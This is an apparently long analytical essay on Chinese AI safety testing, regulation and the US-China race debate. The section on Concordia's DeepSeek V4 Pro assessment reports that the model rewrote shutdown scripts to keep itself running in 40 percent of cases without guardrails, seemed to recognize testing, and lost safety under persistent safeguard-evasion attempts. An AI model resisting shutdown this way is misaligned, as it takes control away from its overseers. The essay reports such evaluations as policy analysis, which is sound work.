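The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and could match published safety test results to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. For nine of those, the results were available by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The total must include many small or minor models that few people would expect a company to test for catastrophic risks. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders cannot check those tests.

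Few people at Chinese AI companies seem to work on safety. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese developers each have 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. Both help run a safety community in China and want to place their own staff in the laboratories, so they have an interest in showing a shortage. Based on conversations with employees, they report that project leads prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities and that companies widely regard slower development as too costly.

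Companies did more in the second half of 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September, then a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offense in Moonshot AI's Kimi in October. A staged release is stronger evidence of commitment to safety than a pledge because the company gives something up, though how much it gives up depends on how long the delay lasts and whether a rival takes the users who have to wait.

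DeepSeek, which had skipped the 2025 pledge, paid Concordia AI to test one of its models and let Concordia publish the results, which DeepSeek had no right to review or veto. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model was less dangerous than the leading models in all five areas tested, and safer than its predecessor. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. When the evaluators persistently tried to get around its safeguards, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100.

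The most awkward result concerned loss of control. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40 percent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with guardrails. The evaluators urged caution here because the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without guardrails, so the 40 percent figure is the relevant one for many users.

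DeepSeek took a risk by giving up control over the findings, so this is better evidence than a signature. But the assessment probably did not delay anything, because the model's name suggests a date of 13 August and Concordia published the assessment on 26 November.

### Regulators and safety bodies

Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market. Under rules from 2023, a company must register a public chatbot or image generator, test it against a bank of questions and give officials access before release. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 systems. Concordia compares the process to licensing, but the test questions cover discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values". The rules therefore show that Beijing is willing to delay a product for *anquan* (safety or security), mostly in the sense of protecting the Party.

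Newer work still mixes political and technical aims. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered the technical standards for generative AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes key parts of the state's approach as "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reports that when Chinese authorities started building a new benchmark for large models in 2026, they were concerned about problems including data leaks and hallucinations.

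The China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025, is the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that the association's main job was to represent China abroad, with few signs that it would test models at home. The association is a coalition of existing institutions centered on Tsinghua University, and in 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers. Some members do test models, including Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and CAICT. In March 2025, the United States added BAAI to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which made cooperation with it harder.

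Shanghai AI Lab's framework with Concordia comes closest to a rule for stopping, though Chinese companies do not have to follow it. It sets yellow lines, at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards, and red lines, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment. When the two organizations tested recent models against the framework in 2025, none crossed a red line.

CAICT gave a clearer idea of official priorities in November 2025, when its researchers ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, they gave loss of control over AGI medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term, though they considered the potential harm very high. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher because they already happen, though they are less severe. Under this method, a risk rises in priority only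 once it looks likely, which may be late if it might be irreversible. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The ranking is also relevant to premise 1. Researchers who expect AGI soon would be unlikely to call losing control of it a distant problem, so the ranking suggests that at least one influential state think tank was not planning around an imminent race to AGI.

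Official attention to loss of control grew in 2026. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set up an AI safety group under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the group's vice-chairs include people from CAICT, the national cyber emergency center and a police research institute. At the group's first meeting in March, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a TC260 report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The report dealt mostly with data leaks and unauthorized actions, but it also proposed limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

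TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The first version, from 2024, already covered loss of control and misuse in biology and cyberattacks, as guidance rather than a formal standard. Earlier in September 2026, China's AI regulator also flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, Concordia AI reported. In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but did not call for slowing down, jacquesthibs noted.

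Binding law has changed less, and China still has no comprehensive AI law, although scholars have drafted several. One of these scholars, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to give the central government explicit power to suspend dangerous AI projects. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to generative AI software in a 2026 opinion, so harm alone does not make a provider liable.

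### How the models and companies score

Concordia has tracked the models themselves since late 2025. Its first results covered models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers and assessed risk in cyber offense, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Risk had risen sharply in all four areas over the previous year, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. It stayed low for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models but spiked for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen.

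In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after introducing a second version of the platform, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These results include models from countries other than China, but they suggest that the growth in Chinese safety research has not yet made models reliably easier to control.

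The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) compares companies' practices instead. In the December 2025 edition, outside experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind grades in the C range. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range, as did two American companies, Meta and xAI. The institute credited Z.ai with sharing more than before about how it assesses risk. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, which disadvantages companies that report to regulators in private.

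## How race advocates and race skeptics read the evidence

Race advocates and race skeptics largely agree on what China has signed and said about AI safety. They disagree about what it implies, and in a different way for each premise of the race argument.

### Premise 1: is China racing to AGI?

The commission that asked Congress for an AGI "Manhattan Project" published a 793-page report with 344 endnotes. Garrison Lovely searched it for evidence to support Jacob Helberg's remark that China is racing toward AGI and found none. He wrote in Obsolete that the report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages urging the United States to build it. The commissioners also referred to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and mistook OpenAI for a model, which made Lovely doubt their technical judgment. He compared the claim that China is racing to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American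 hawks warned of a Soviet lead that did not exist. But he was careful not to assert that China is not racing. The lack of evidence in the report removes one reason to believe premise 1 but does not show that it is false.

Skeptics who reject the claim that China is racing to build AGI point to its plans and spending. According to Transformer, the government's most comprehensive AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that Party leaders ask what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng thinks the focus on industry suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialized data and too few advanced chips to rely entirely on scale.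 The government has also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researched the race narrative with Transformer's reporter, calls the idea of a race to a decisive and lasting advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing it could make it come true. Among its evidence for this effect, Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said the first line of the American AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. One remark proves little, but the effect is plausible because officials who want caution are in a weaker position when the other country has just declared a race.

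Race advocates can point to the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, who have all said they want to build AGI, though Transformer notes that their companies spend a fraction of what American laboratories do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese laboratories defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one of several long-term goals. They also described DeepSeek as partly state-owned. State money makes a company's pursuit of AGI harder to distinguish from a state AGI program, though the two are different.

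Both sides can cite China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026. Its promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" is noncommittal, as Transformer points out. But *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the plan lists AI as the top frontier technology, ahead of quantum computing and fusion.

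The capability gap has also narrowed. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on the Arena benchmark in March 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that Chinese models were only months behind. Yet American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's.

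A small gap between Chinese and American AI is evidence of China's ability more than its intent to race, because a country content to follow would also end up a few months behind. Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk, described China as such a follower in an account that the pseudonymous essayist Gwern relayed in a comment, which Lovely reprinted. After meeting investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024, Hsu reported that no one there was racing and that the people he met expected to catch up a few years after any American breakthrough.

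Chip purchases are also ambiguous evidence. In *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Brian Tse, the host asked why China had refused Nvidia's H20 chips if it was in an all-out race. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The companies evidently want the computing power, while the government also wants a domestic chip industry and, according to Fudan University, worries about tampering and backdoors in American hardware. Refusing chips fits a long contest for self-sufficiency better than a sprint to AGI.

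Sheehan's language has become less reassuring. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes of "an accelerating race" to build the most powerful systems first. He does not say that Beijing has made AGI a national goal, but skeptics who quote his earlier remarks should also quote this one.

### Premise 2: cheap talk and costly acts

Tse, Concordia's founder, disputed premise 2 in Time magazine. His article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, opens with the reasoning he rejects: "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary of his case, consumer AI products in China must pass tests before release, which no American law required, and national standards address catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The host added that leading American companies were doing roughly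 the same testing voluntarily. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that Beijing has repeatedly shown it is open to dialogue.

The obvious objection is that Beijing could express concern about AI safety without meaning it. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes this objection precise. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if it is false. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 25 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that Beijing is sincere, meaning willing to accept real limits on its own developers. All the numbers here are invented.

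| Evidence | Likelihood if sincere | Likelihood if insincere | Ratio | Chance of sincerity afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech about AI risk | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 27% |
| Delaying a flagship model for an inspected safety test | 30% | 5% | 6 | 67% |
| No such delay | 70% | 95% | 0.7 | 20% |

A speech about AI safety barely changes the odds that a government is sincere, because an insincere government would probably give it too. Delaying its best model would multiply those odds by six. Not delaying would lower them only a little, since even a sincere government might not want to hold back its best model while its rival carried on.

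Repeated statements add little evidence either, because a government that has adopted a line will keep repeating it whether or not it means it. Treating ten speeches as independent evidence would therefore raise the estimate too far, from 25 to about 50 percent.

DeepSeek let Concordia publish test results without keeping a veto, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. These steps come closest to costly signals of concern about dangerous models, but companies took them, not the government, and neither company appears to have given up very much. The government's registration rules also delay products, but mostly to control content.

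Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026, according to Graylin and colleagues, that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Such controls would be a costlier step, because foreign customers supply a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue. But Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's forum that it was unclear whether the discussion stemmed from worry about alignment or fear of leaking technology. A government that cared only about leaks would be just as likely to impose such controls, so they would be little evidence of concern about safety.

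Talks can become more informative as they get more detailed. Sheehan accepts that American officials can't take Chinese assurances at face value, but he argues that a sustained dialogue often makes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on the safeguards. A government that had never tested for a danger would struggle to answer technical questions about the tests. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official who values talks because they reveal Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. If Chinese negotiators expect that, they have good reason to say less.

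Alvin Wang Graylin, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, thinks the focus on sincerity is partly misplaced. He agrees with skeptics of Beijing that it gives up little by making its offers, but he would judge an arrangement by whether it improves on the status quo and gives each side something new to check. As a precedent, he cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while expecting to remain adversaries.

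### Does China ask for restraint because it is behind?

Xiaomeng Lu says in DigiChina's forum that when Chinese models lagged, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority, and that their rhetoric became more forward-leaning as the models approached the frontier. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect if Beijing were urging restraint mainly to hold the United States back. A country that is behind benefits when everyone slows down, so that motive should have made Chinese concern greatest when Chinese models were weakest.

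Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the balance between control and growth has moved in cycles with China's view of its own technological and economic position. Leaders put economic stimulus first after ChatGPT's release, when China seemed to be behind. After DeepSeek's R1 model brought new confidence in early 2025, they promised to create and improve AI laws.

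China's response to Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown also fits poorly with this objection. A government that wanted to slow the leader down should have welcomed the call. Instead, a Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The state-backed Global Times wrote that the real aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

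But even if this defense of Beijing's motives is right, a Chinese rejection of a slowdown would still be evidence for premise 2, which predicts it, though Amodei's request for tighter chip controls makes that evidence weaker. The Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think both American camps, those who would slow down and those who would not, are trying to contain China.

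Lu argues that the rhetoric changed because, as Chinese models compete for foreign users, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share those audiences' concerns. This explanation is not especially flattering either, because the leaders would have that reason to sound responsible whether or not anyone in Beijing was worried.

### Party control and the influence of scientists

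Another objection accepts that Beijing takes *anquan* (safety or security) seriously but holds that the term differs from what Western researchers mean by safety. The China Media Project examined a Chinese standard that took effect in November 2025 and requires developers to test models with at least 2,000 questions. The standard lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Sample questions drafted with the help of a body behind the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge contributed to the standard, which suggests that they understood "safety" to include these political risks.

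Remler goes further and calls China's AI governance "an instrument of political control". Graylin's conversations in Shanghai in July 2026 partly support him. People close to the regulators described safety as security and information control, while the laboratories treated it as compliance and gave loss of control little priority. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress in Beijing, and thinks cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI in cyberattacks or biology is more likely to succeed.

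Sheehan's account of the same rules suggests a reply to the Party-control objection. Regulators built their registration and testing system to police online information, then used it for labels on AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards on AI agents. They could add tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way. The Party's motives might even favor such tests, since an AI system that nobody could control would be an independent center of power, which Remler stresses the Party does not tolerate. There is plenty of reason to doubt that Chinese leaders would share Western priorities or let foreigners inspect their models, but little in the objection to suggest that they would be careless about loss of control.

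The people in China who speak most clearly about catastrophic risk are often scientists, who do not decide policy. But they have had some success. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association a significant victory for a group of "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned about such risks. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that technology and policy circles are more intertwined in China than in the United States, and Concordia helps write national standards. Still, helping to write a standard takes much less influence than stopping a training run, and the association's influence in China was untested when the Carnegie Endowment described it.

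### Premises 3 and 4: fear of a careful winner

Many race advocates would fear a Chinese lead even if China proved to be as careful as Tse believes, because the harms they have in mind are deliberate. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on human enforcers for surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. As an example of a military danger, the company cites its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had an equivalent.

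*2028* describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens chip controls, stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that a close contest would push companies in both countries to skip safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. This is a version of premise 3, but Anthropic uses it to argue for a bigger American lead rather than fewer rules. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict.

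Remler reaches a similar fear without relying on the race. *Red Lines* measures danger by what Chinese models can do and criticizes the race framing for hiding that danger. In Remler's view, a model that can run a cyberattack or help suppress dissent is a threat even if an American model is better. He reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Chinese safety work is relevant to that risk because better safeguards would reduce it. It is much less relevant to Remler's larger worry about how the Party would deliberately use AI.

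Critics say race advocates have not shown how a lead turns into domination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of ignoring contradictory evidence.

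Gwern raises the same problem from the winner's side. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year before China, and China then starts its own crash program. "Then what?" Gwern asks. The United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories, bomb them, sell them the technology, or enjoy a year of growth until they caught up. Anthropic argues that a lead would give democracies time to set the rules and leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. Whether a year or two is enough depends on how China would respond to the gap, and Gwern expects it to race in earnest.

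Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also treats the US lead as leverage. In May 2026 he said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China was interested in guardrails for the same reason, according to Fudan University. He wanted the talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, a goal that limits neither government. ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that this approach ties cooperation to "a moving variable". If China catches up, Bessent's reason for talking disappears just as both countries have equally dangerous systems. Sheehan's alternative, "AI safety in parallel", does not depend on who is ahead. Each government would reduce risks for its own reasons and share some of its methods, and a binding agreement would be a bonus.

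### What the pacing proposals assume about China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each laboratory, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He did not require that order, and Anthropic committed only to the first. The plan therefore assumes that democracies can start without China and that the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

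The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Amodei hoped that slowing down might give safety work an extra year or two, but in May Anthropic had put the American lead at "at least several months". A delay that long could erase the lead unless China also slowed down, either by agreement or for lack of chips. This helps explain why he wants export controls so much.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The group's members think making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. They want the United States to pause first, and to resume slowly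 if negotiations fail. The pause is meant to "signal seriousness to China", and would be the kind of costly signal that race advocates demand from Beijing.

Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) assumes instead that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib therefore wants Washington to threaten "throttling" as leverage for a mutual deal. But Sheehan warns against making safety a bargaining chip, because a government that improves safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

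### False claims and insincere people

Skeptics often go from calling the race claim false to calling the people who make it insincere, but these charges need separate evidence. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". If so, that is a reason to distrust Altman, but premise 1 still has to be checked against Chinese budgets and computing capacity. Leopold Aschenbrenner set up a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers shortly after publishing his forecast. He may have been profiting from a story or acting on his beliefs, but neither motive would settle whether the forecast is right.

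A source's funding is not a reliable guide to its position on the race either. Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, is the main funder of Transformer, which called the race narrative overstated. The foundation also paid for *Red Lines*, which calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American security.
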